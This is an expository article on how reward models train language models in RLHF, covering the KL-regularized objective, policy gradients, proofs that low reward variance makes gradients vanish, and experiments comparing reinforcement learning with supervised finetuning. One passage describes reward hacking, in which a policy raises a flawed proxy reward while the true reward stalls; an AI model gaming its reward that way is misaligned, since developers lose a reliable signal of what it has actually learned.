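# Reward variance, vanishing gradients and what makes a reward model an effective teacher

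## How a reward model trains a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model toward qualities that people can recognize but cannot easily write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or a fitting tone. A second neural network, the reward model, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers often describe the reward model as a teacher because its scores are the language model's only guide at this stage to which answers are better.

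RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. It is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides into supervised finetuning on example answers, preference finetuning (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward comes from a rule or a test, such as a correct final answer or passed unit tests, and needs no learned reward model. Most of the mathematics below applies to both learned and verifiable rewards, since the training algorithm uses only the reward's numerical value.

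### The policy and its starting point

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens produced so far, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the sum. Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

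$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{l=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{softmax}\big(f_\theta(x,y_{<l})\big)_{y_l}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $f_\theta$ for the function that computes the logits, and $y_{<l}$ for the tokens before position $l$. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the RLHF literature calls the language model in training the policy. The action is normally the entire answer, and the model receives one reward, when the answer is complete.

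A pretrained model is a poor starting point because it may not answer the prompt. In Lambert's example, it may continue "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. Supervised finetuning fixes this by training the model to predict, token by token, the desirable answers in a set of examples. The result is the initial policy, $\pi_0$. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the early pattern for this training, used roughly 10,000 examples in this step. It then trained the reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts and used another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

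### Fitting a reward model to preferences

People find it hard to grade an answer on an absolute scale and easier to say which of two answers they prefer. Preference data therefore consist of a prompt, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. To turn such comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two scores:

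$$P(y_c \succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The reward model itself is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one score at the end of the answer. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability above, averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If both answers score the same, the loss on that pair is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 point higher and to 0.05 if it scores 3 points higher, but rises to 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the loss, so the absolute level of a reward has no meaning. The loss depends on the size of the gap, but only for pairs in the dataset. The gap between the reward model's scores for two answers that the policy produces later depends on how the network generalizes.

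The learned score is a proxy reward. It stands in for a ground truth reward, a theoretical score that expresses what people really want. Nobody can observe the ground truth reward directly, so experimenters often use a strong reward model in its place. Even as an idealization it is a little shaky, because annotators disagree. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the agreement between annotators as 68% in one well-known RLHF project and 72% in another. Verifiable rewards are usually proxies too. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, point out that rewards for mathematics rarely check the intermediate steps and that unit tests never cover everything a program should do.

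### The objective and its optimum

With a reward in hand, training looks for a policy that scores well without straying too far from where it began. For a set of prompts $\mathcal{S}$ the objective is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{S}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers from the current policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\lambda$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

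One reason for the penalty is to limit reward hacking, in which a policy that optimizes a flawed proxy hard enough can keep raising the proxy reward while the ground truth reward stalls or falls. Korbak and colleagues give another reason, which holds even for a flawless reward. Without the penalty, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, or on several if they tie, and the model's language loses its variety.

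For any single prompt the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives $r=\lambda\log(\pi^*/\pi_0)+\lambda\log Z$, and put the result back into the objective. Everything collapses to $\lambda\log Z(x)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on the policy, and its best value, zero, requires $\pi_\theta=\pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the initial policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same optimum for learned and verifiable rewards alike.

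Suppose two answers are equally likely under the initial policy and their rewards differ by 1. The optimal policy produces the higher-reward answer 2.7 times as often as the other at $\lambda=1$, and about 22,000 times as often at $\lambda=0.1$. An answer that the initial policy could never produce stays at probability zero, whatever its reward.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it sums over every possible answer. Training therefore has to approach the optimum in small steps, and the formula doesn't give the number of steps needed. That number matters in practice because developers commonly run only a few passes over the prompts and stop long before reaching the optimum.

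### The policy gradient

The steps follow the gradient of the objective, the direction in weight space along which it rises fastest. For the reward part, and one prompt, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

$$A(x,y)=r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y')]$$

The advantage $A$ is an answer's reward minus the policy's average reward on that prompt. The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ points toward weights that make answer $y$ more likely. Training pushes the probability of an answer up if its reward is above the average and down if it is below, in proportion to the reward's distance from the average and how often the policy produces the answer.

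The expected reward is $\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so differentiating the expected reward gives the formula with the raw reward in place of the advantage. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that subtracting the average reward leaves this gradient unchanged. The terms $\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ sum to the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so any constant multiplied by them contributes nothing. The KL penalty adds another term, but it is zero at the first step because the policy still equals the initial policy and the divergence is at its minimum, so the direction of that step depends only on the reward term.

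Since the sum over all answers is out of reach, algorithms estimate it from samples, and the popular ones differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains an extra network, the critic, to predict the reward to come from each partial answer, and measures the outcome against that prediction.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts from each reward the mean reward of the others.
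- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation, a step known as group normalization.

If four sampled answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, RLOO gives the successful answer an advantage of 1 and each of the others −0.33, while GRPO gives 1.73 and −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, both methods give every answer an advantage of zero, so the reward contributes no gradient.

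These samples are all on-policy, meaning that they come from the policy being trained and change as it changes. Answers from a fixed dataset are off-policy. A reward model can behave quite differently on the two. In an experiment in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a reward model trained only on pairs of answers from a dataset ordered 76% of such pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs that the initial policy had produced.

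### Ranking accuracy, reward variance and reward scale

Those percentages are ranking accuracies. For a proxy reward $r_P$, a ground truth reward $r_G$ and some distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over pairs of answers, Razin and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{acc}_{x,\mathcal{D}}(r_P)=\mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{sign}(r_P(x,y)-r_P(x,y'))=\mathrm{sign}(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y'))\big]\Big]$$

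The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two rewards order the pair the same way and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is popular largely because it is convenient. As Shang and colleagues note, computing it requires only preference labels, which annotators can supply, and not the ground truth reward itself.

Reward variance measures how widely the scores spread over the policy's own answers to one prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big]$$

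The bracket contains the advantage, so reward variance is simply the average squared advantage. It is also half the mean squared difference between the rewards of two answers drawn independently from the policy:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Expanding the square on the right gives $\mathbb{E}[r^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[r]^2+\mathbb{E}[r^2]$, which is twice the variance, and the factor of one half cancels the doubling. Variance therefore depends on the size of each difference but not its sign, whereas accuracy depends only on the sign.

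Reward scale is the overall size of a reward model's scores across all prompts. Multiplying every reward by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$. A reward model that scores from −10 to 10 therefore has a hundred times the variance of an otherwise identical one that scores from −1 to 1. Razin and colleagues bring reward models to a common scale before they compare variances.

Reward models on a common scale can still differ greatly on a single prompt. For example, a prompt might ask for a summary of an article and have three possible answers: a faithful summary, a summary that misses the main point, and gibberish. The policy produces each summary 49% of the time and gibberish 2% of the time. Two reward models score the answers as follows.

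| Answer | Probability | Wide-gap model | Narrow-gap model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful summary | 0.49 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Misses the main point | 0.49 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Gibberish | 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reward variance | | 0.204 | 0.020 |

Both models order all three pairs correctly, so both have perfect ranking accuracy, and both use the range from 0 to 1. But the wide-gap model's variance is ten times as large, and nearly all of it comes from the gap between the two summaries, the distinction that the policy most needs to learn. The narrow-gap model's large gaps are between the summaries and gibberish, which the policy hardly ever produces. The advantage of the faithful summary is 0.46 under the wide-gap model and 0.07 under the narrow-gap model, so the first push toward that summary is almost seven times weaker under the latter. In general, low reward variance forces the gradient of the expected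 reward toward zero, however accurate the ranking.

In reinforcement learning textbooks, "variance" mostly refers to the variance of gradient estimates, which is how much the estimated gradient changes from one batch of samples to the next. This variance is unwanted, and subtracting an average reward is a standard way to reduce it. The subtraction doesn't change reward variance, because it shifts all the scores for a prompt equally.

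The other use concerns a reward model's uncertainty about a single answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains reward models that output a mean and a variance for each answer. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which scores the same answer repeatedly while switching off random parts of the network. Reward variance is different from this uncertainty, because a reward model can have no uncertainty about any score and still give all of a policy's answers nearly the same one.

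### Four views of a good teacher

A developer with a policy, a set of prompts, a limited training budget and several reward models needs to choose the reward model that will raise the ground truth reward the most. Most benchmarks are based on the view that this is the one with the highest ranking accuracy. Razin and colleagues argue that an effective reward model must also induce sufficient reward variance on the answers of the particular policy it trains. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that variance helps when it comes from score differences between better and worse answers, but does harm when it comes from differences between equally good answers. Shang and colleagues judge each reward error by its effect on learning, and prove that an error can slow the rise of the ground truth reward, leave it almost unchanged or even speed it up.

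## Why gradients vanish when sampled answers score alike

All four views of a good teacher share the premise that low reward variance forces the gradient of the expected reward toward zero. The proof is shortest for a toy policy with one adjustable number per answer. One more inequality extends the proof to a language model that generates text token by token.

### One trainable logit per answer

Suppose a prompt has a fixed list of possible answers and the policy stores a separate trainable logit $\theta_y$ for each. Theorists call this a tabular policy. Write $V$ for the expected reward, $\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)$, leaving out the prompt for brevity. Raising one logit makes its own answer more likely and every other answer less likely, because the probabilities must still sum to one:

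$$\frac{\partial \pi(y')}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y')\big(\mathbb{1}[y'=y]-\pi(y)\big)$$

Multiplying by the rewards and summing over $y'$ gives

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big)=\pi(y)\,A(y)$$

Under this formula, the logit of an excellent answer hardly moves if the policy almost never gives that answer, and the logit of a common answer hardly moves if the answer scores about average. A good deal of older theory starts from the formula, including *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) and *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020).

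To get the length of the whole gradient, square the components, add them and take the root. A probability is at most 1, so its square is no larger than itself:

$$\|\nabla V\|=\sqrt{\sum_y\pi(y)^2A(y)^2}\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_y\pi(y)\,A(y)^2}=\mathrm{STD}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]$$

The right-hand side is the reward standard deviation, the square root of the reward variance. In the earlier example of two summaries and a piece of gibberish, the wide-gap model has a reward standard deviation of 0.45 and a gradient of length 0.31. The narrow-gap model has a reward standard deviation of 0.14 and a gradient of length 0.04. The narrow-gap gradient is a smaller fraction of its limit because most of that model's reward variance comes from the gibberish, and the gibberish's 2% probability shrinks its component of the gradient.

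### From a table of answers to a language model

A language model has no separate logit for each answer. Its weights serve all answers at once, so a change to one weight shifts many probabilities together. The general policy gradient is the average of $A(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ over the policy's answers, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality applies to any such average of a product: it cannot exceed the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. Hence

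$$\|\nabla_\theta V\|\;\le\;\mathrm{STD}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)]\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\|^2\big]}$$

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) prove the bound in this form in *RAGEN-2*, a study of language model agents. For any direction $u$ of length one in weight space, the gradient's component along $u$ is the average of $A(y)$ times $u\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$. By Cauchy-Schwarz, this component is at most the root-mean-square advantage, which is the reward standard deviation, times the root-mean-square of $u\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$, which is at most the square root in the formula. This holds for every direction, including the gradient's own, so it bounds the gradient's length. The square root measures how sensitive the log-probabilities of answers are to the weights, and it does not depend on the reward. It is fixed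 for a given network and policy, so the gradient goes to zero as the reward standard deviation does.

The result entered the language model literature in a slightly different form. Two years before the study of reward models as teachers, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for rewards between −1 and 1

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\|\;\le\;6\,L\,\gamma(x;\theta)\;\mathrm{STD}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]^{2/3}$$

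Here $L$ is the length of the answer in tokens, and $\gamma$ is the largest norm, over all partial answers, of the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the weights. This norm is the furthest the logits can move per unit of change in the weights.

The proof splits the answers by whether their reward lies within a threshold $c$ of the average. Those outside the threshold have a total probability of at most $\mathrm{STD}^2/c^2$ by Chebyshev's inequality, so they contribute at most $4L\gamma\,\mathrm{STD}^2/c^2$ to the gradient. Those within it may be common, but their rewards are so close to the average that they contribute at most $2L\gamma c$. Lowering $c$ tightens the second limit but loosens the first. Setting $c=\mathrm{STD}^{2/3}$ makes both limits multiples of $\mathrm{STD}^{2/3}$, and adding them bounds the gradient's norm by $6L\gamma\,\mathrm{STD}^{2/3}$.

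The exponent of two thirds is an artifact of this method of proof. In the same proof, each token adds at most $2\gamma$ to the length of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$, so the whole vector has length at most $2L\gamma$. Putting that into the Cauchy-Schwarz bound gives $2L\gamma\,\mathrm{STD}$, which is always tighter than the published bound. At a reward standard deviation of 0.01, it is $0.02L\gamma$, while the published bound is $0.28L\gamma$. Neither is an estimate of the actual gradient's size, because $\gamma$ is a worst case over every partial answer the model could write. The argument requires only that the bound go to zero with the standard deviation, which is true of both.

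### The same limit under PPO

PPO follows the gradient of the expected reward only approximately. At the start of each iteration, it freezes a copy of the policy, samples answers from that copy, and usually takes several gradient steps on them. It weights each answer's advantage by the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability under the frozen copy. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio outside the range from $1-\delta$ to $1+\delta$.

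Razin, Zhou and colleagues prove that PPO's gradient differs from the gradient of the expected reward by at most

$$\frac{12\,L\,\gamma(x;\theta)}{\delta}\cdot\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi_{\bar\theta}$ is the frozen copy and TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities. At the start of an iteration the policies are identical, the distance is zero and PPO's gradient vanishes whenever the ordinary one does. A variant of PPO that replaces clipping with a KL penalty toward the frozen copy has a similar bound, with $4\lambda$ in place of $12/\delta$.

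The guarantee is strongest at the first step of each iteration and weakens quickly as the policy moves. With a clipping range of 0.2, the factor $12/\delta$ is 60, and a total variation distance of 0.005 adds more to the limit than a reward standard deviation of 0.01 does. But PPO keeps refreshing the frozen copy, so the two policies typically stay close. In the experiments below, PPO did stall where the theory predicts.

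### Low rewards, exact gradients and shared optimizers

These bounds don't depend on the average reward. The gradient is as small when every probable answer scores −0.9 as when every probable answer scores 0.9. A policy that already scores 0.9 has little left to gain, but one stuck at −0.9 may be missing a far better answer that it gives too rarely to affect the variance. A developer can't distinguish these situations from the size of the gradient.

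The bounds limit the exact gradient, which an algorithm would compute if it could score every possible answer, so the problem doesn't come from poor sampling. Drawing more samples only gives a better estimate of a vector that is close to zero.

Supervised finetuning still produces a large gradient when the correct answer is unlikely. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.001 and reward 1, while every other answer has reward −1. In the tabular case, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the correct answer's logit is 0.001 × 1.998, or about 0.002. Supervised finetuning maximizes the log probability of the correct answer, so its gradient is $1-\pi(y)$, or 0.999. That is 500 times as large, and it is largest when the policy gives the correct answer the least probability. But supervised finetuning requires somebody to supply the correct answer.

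Adam, the usual optimizer for this kind of training, does little to fix the problem. It rescales gradients that are small overall, but it works on the combined gradient of a whole batch of prompts. If one prompt contributes a vector of length 1 and a flat prompt contributes one of length 0.001, the flat prompt barely affects the direction of the step. A higher learning rate fails for the same reason. Adam sets the step size separately for each weight, so in principle it could help a weight that only flat prompts use, but the prompts in a batch share the network's weights. Razin, Zhou and colleagues ran their main experiments with Adam, and the model still improved little on the flat prompts.

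### The older finding about near-deterministic policies

Reinforcement learning theorists had encountered vanishing softmax gradients before, mostly in policies that were nearly deterministic. A softmax policy can never give an answer a probability of exactly 0 or 1. As Agarwal and colleagues note, the best policy is deterministic, so training can approach it only by sending the logits to infinity. The gradient shrinks toward zero near any deterministic policy, which is a serious obstacle only if the policy has settled on a bad answer.

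Low reward variance also explains why the gradient vanishes when the policy almost always gives the same answer, since almost every sample then gets the same reward. If the policy gives that answer with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the reward variance is at most $4\varepsilon$.

*An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2021) calls a policy sub-optimally saturated when it concentrates its probability on sub-optimal actions. This can result from a bad initialization, or from a change in the environment after training has converged, and standard estimators need many updates to recover. *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) describes a "softmax gravity well", in which optimizing any expectation under a softmax is sensitive to the starting point.

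According to Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, escape from a bad near-deterministic policy can be exponentially slow. Answers worse than the currently most probable answer have negative advantages. Lowering their probability makes the most probable answer even more likely, and the best answer can at first lose probability. Their method gates each term of the gradient by the product of the answer's advantage and its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. They prove that the method converges to the best policy in tabular problems. The proof doesn't apply to a neural network whose parameters are shared across inputs, but on a task built from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method still recovered from bad starting points faster than the standard gradient.

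A language model is rarely near-deterministic over whole answers, since it can phrase the same content in thousands of ways. Both the 2023 paper and Razin, Wang and colleagues in 2025 therefore treat the older finding as having limited relevance to language models. The condition on reward variance covers more cases. A model that produces a thousand different wordings of one wrong answer is far from deterministic, but if they all score the same, the gradient is zero.

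Mei and colleagues give an older example of this wider kind in their paper on convergence rates. They consider three actions with rewards 5, 4 and 4, and a policy that gives the best action a tiny probability $2\varepsilon$ and splits the rest about evenly between the other two. The expected reward is about 1 below the maximum, but the gradient has norm at most $3\varepsilon$. They used the example to show that any guarantee of progress must depend on the probability of the best action. It also shows that a gradient can vanish without any one answer dominating the policy.

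### Why high variance does not guarantee a large gradient

The inequality runs in one direction only. Low variance forces a small gradient, but high variance merely permits a large one.

Take a tabular policy with $N$ equally likely answers, half scoring +1 and half −1. The average reward is 0 and the variance is 1, the highest possible for rewards in this range. Each component of the gradient is $\pm1/N$, so

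$$\|\nabla V\|=\sqrt{N\cdot\frac{1}{N^2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}$$

With 10,000 answers, the gradient has length 0.01, a hundredth of the bound. The rewards separate good answers from bad as sharply as possible, but each answer has its own logit, so learning from one good answer doesn't raise the logits of the other 4,999.

Now suppose the policy writes its answers token by token, and all the good answers begin with "Yes" and all the bad ones with "No". The gradient on the first token's logits has components of +0.5 and −0.5, so its length is 0.71 however many answers there are. The answers, their probabilities and the reward variance are the same as before, but the good answers now share a first token, so their small contributions to the gradient add up. Reward variance limits how large the gradient can be, but how close a real model comes to that limit depends on how its weights link different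 answers, which reward variance does not measure.

Reward variance at the start of training also doesn't determine which action the policy will come to favor. Mei and colleagues compare two starting policies for three actions with rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The first gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, and training quickly finds the best action. The second swaps the first two probabilities. Its starting variance is close to the first policy's, 0.038 compared with 0.044, but the gradient on the second-best action's logit is more than four times that on the best action's, because the second-best action is five times as common. The policy comes to choose the second-best action almost every time, and the variance collapses. Once the second-best action has a probability of 99% and the best one 1%, the gradient on the best action's logit is only about 0.001.

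A small gradient at the first step does not by itself prove that training will be slow, because the gradient could grow quickly as the weights change. Razin, Wang and colleagues closed this gap in the argument in 2025 by proving a lower bound on training time, which is part of the case for reward variance.

### The first experiments

In their 2023 paper, Razin, Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text generation datasets. They trained GPT-2 on two datasets and T5-base on the other five. They ran reinforcement learning with PPO directly on the pretrained models and compared the results with supervised finetuning on reference answers. The rewards were mostly automatic measures of overlap with a reference text, such as ROUGE and METEOR. For IMDB, a set of film reviews, the reward came from a learned sentiment classifier.

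For 5,000 training prompts per dataset, they sampled ten answers to each prompt and computed the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. Three datasets had a noticeable number of prompts whose rewards had a low mean and almost no spread: NarrativeQA (questions about stories), ToTTo (describing a table in one sentence) and CommonGen (writing a sentence from given concepts). This often happened because the pretrained model continued the input text instead of doing the task, and all such continuations scored about equally badly.

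They then asked whether the mean reward changed more during training for prompts whose rewards varied more at the start. The table gives the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the absolute change in its mean reward, along with the mean training reward before and after.

| Dataset | Correlation, RL | Correlation, supervised | Reward before | After RL | After supervised |
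|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 |
| ToTTo | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 |
| CommonGen | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 |
| IWSLT 2017 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 |
| DailyDialog | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 |
| IMDB | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

The effect is clearest on NarrativeQA, where reinforcement learning left rewards unchanged for prompts with little initial reward spread and did not raise the average reward. Supervised finetuning more than quadrupled the average, and a prompt's initial spread hardly mattered. Reinforcement learning also fell well short of supervised finetuning on ToTTo and CommonGen, but did slightly better on IWSLT 2017, DailyDialog and IMDB. Across the seven datasets, the more low-spread prompts a dataset had, the worse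 reinforcement learning did relative to supervised finetuning.

IMDB has the highest correlation under both methods because its low-spread prompts mostly had high rewards already and did not need to change. CommonGen, one of the three affected datasets, shows only a weak correlation. The gap between the two methods is therefore more informative than either column alone. But the gap could also arise because supervised finetuning trains on the reference answers, while reinforcement learning has to find good answers by sampling and may never do so in an enormous space of possible texts.

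To rule this out, the same team built tasks small enough for them to compute the exact gradient. They turned three datasets into classification problems for small networks: MNIST and CIFAR10, which contain images, and STS-B, in which the model rates how similar two sentences are. During pretraining, each image had five correct labels and each sentence pair had three, and the network learned to spread its probability roughly evenly over them. During finetuning, each example had a single correct label with reward 1, and all other labels earned −1.

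For 90% of the examples, the correct label was among the pretraining labels. An image network gave the correct label a probability of about one fifth, and the reward standard deviation was about 0.8. For the other 10%, the researchers chose a label from outside the pretraining set, so every label to which the network gave a high probability earned −1 and the standard deviation was close to zero.

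The gradients were exact, so sampling could not be the obstacle. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward on the low-spread examples in a reasonable time, though it did so on the rest. Supervised finetuning quickly reached the maximum reward on both groups. Replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent made the stall worse, and changing the learning rate made no noticeable difference. In another run, the researchers raised the reward for a wrong label from −1 to 0.5, so the low-spread examples started with a fairly high average reward. Training on these examples still stalled, as the theory predicts.

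### How much slower

The 2023 paper also bounds the training time in a simple case, a linear classifier with orthonormal inputs and a very small learning rate. The classifier initially mislabels an example and assigns equal probability to all the wrong labels. The time until the correct label becomes the most likely is then at least of order $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$ for reinforcement learning and at most of order $\ln(1/\mathrm{STD})$ for supervised finetuning, where STD is the example's initial reward standard deviation.

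The reason lies in the speed at which the correct label's logit catches up with the others. Let $\mu$ be the correct logit minus a wrong one, $K$ the number of labels and $N$ the number of training examples. Then

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt}=\frac{2K\,e^{\mu}}{N\,(e^{\mu}+K-1)^2}\ \ \text{(reinforcement learning)},\qquad \frac{d\mu}{dt}=\frac{K}{N\,(e^{\mu}+K-1)}\ \ \text{(supervised)}$$

When $\mu$ is far below zero, the speed of supervised learning is almost constant, while the speed of reinforcement learning is proportional to $e^{\mu}$ and so nearly zero.

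Solving the equations for one training example with ten labels shows that reinforcement learning slows down far more than supervised finetuning when the correct label starts with a lower logit. If that logit starts 5 below the others, the reward standard deviation is 0.055, and reinforcement learning needs about 600 units of time while supervised finetuning needs 4.6. If it starts 10 below, the standard deviation is 0.0045, and reinforcement learning needs about 89,000 units while supervised finetuning needs 9.1.

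A real language model shares its weights across prompts, so progress on one prompt can help the model improve on another where it had plateaued. This cannot happen in the linear model, because its inputs are orthonormal and training on one does not change the outputs for the others. The calculation therefore explains the mechanism better than it predicts training times.

The experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, which were small models even in 2023, and none of the rewards came from human preferences. The pretrained models also often did not attempt the task at the start, which makes flat rewards especially likely. Razin, Zhou and colleagues listed larger models and learned reward models as the next step, and asked how the way a reward model is trained affects vanishing gradients.

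More recently, Wang and colleagues measured the gradient itself in a larger model. Their main experiments use Qwen2.5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters. They sorted training prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and found that the part of the gradient that comes from the reward grew steadily from the lowest group to the highest. Some of it remained even at near-zero variance, but they judge that this remainder carried almost no useful signal. The part that comes from the KL penalty and from an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, was about the same in all six groups. A prompt whose answers score alike can therefore still change the policy, but mostly through the penalty and the bonus, which do not depend on the quality of the answers.

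## The case for judging reward models by ranking accuracy

A vanishing gradient slows learning, but if the reward model ranks answers correctly, the developer can train for longer. If the reward model scores bad answers above good ones, a strong gradient only brings the policy to the bad answers sooner. On this view, a developer should pick the reward model that ranks answers most accurately and accept the extra training steps.

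### Direction and speed

The argument is easiest to state when every answer is either good or bad and a grader gives it a reward of 1 or 0. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed what GRPO does when such a grader makes mistakes. Let TPR be the share of good answers that the grader accepts, and FPR the share of bad answers that it accepts. The outcome depends on the difference, known as Youden's index:

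$$J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$$

This index also measures ranking. Given one good answer and one bad one, the grader scores the good one higher with probability TPR(1 − FPR) and the bad one higher with probability FPR(1 − TPR). The first probability minus the second is $J$.

Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives a bad answer, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the reward standard deviation. With small steps, $p$ changes at the rate

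$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether bad answers disappear or take over. At $J=0$ the policy has nothing to learn from. When $J$ is positive, its size affects only how long the bad answers take to disappear. Suppose a grader rejects 20% of good answers, and its rate of accepting bad ones rises from 10% to 45%. Then $J$ falls from 0.7 to 0.35, and late in training the policy needs twice as long to reach the same error rate. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". They tested it by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted test results. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

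The theory assumes that the grader's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is good or bad. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders and found that random mistakes do mostly slow learning down. In one of these studies, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still climbed from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% under clean rewards. But a different model collapsed when they flipped 30%, although $J$ was still 0.4. Even when mistakes only slow learning, a model with a fixed training budget often ends up worse. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports losses of 8–10% from synthetic label errors and 6–12% from real ones in experiments on mathematics and database queries.

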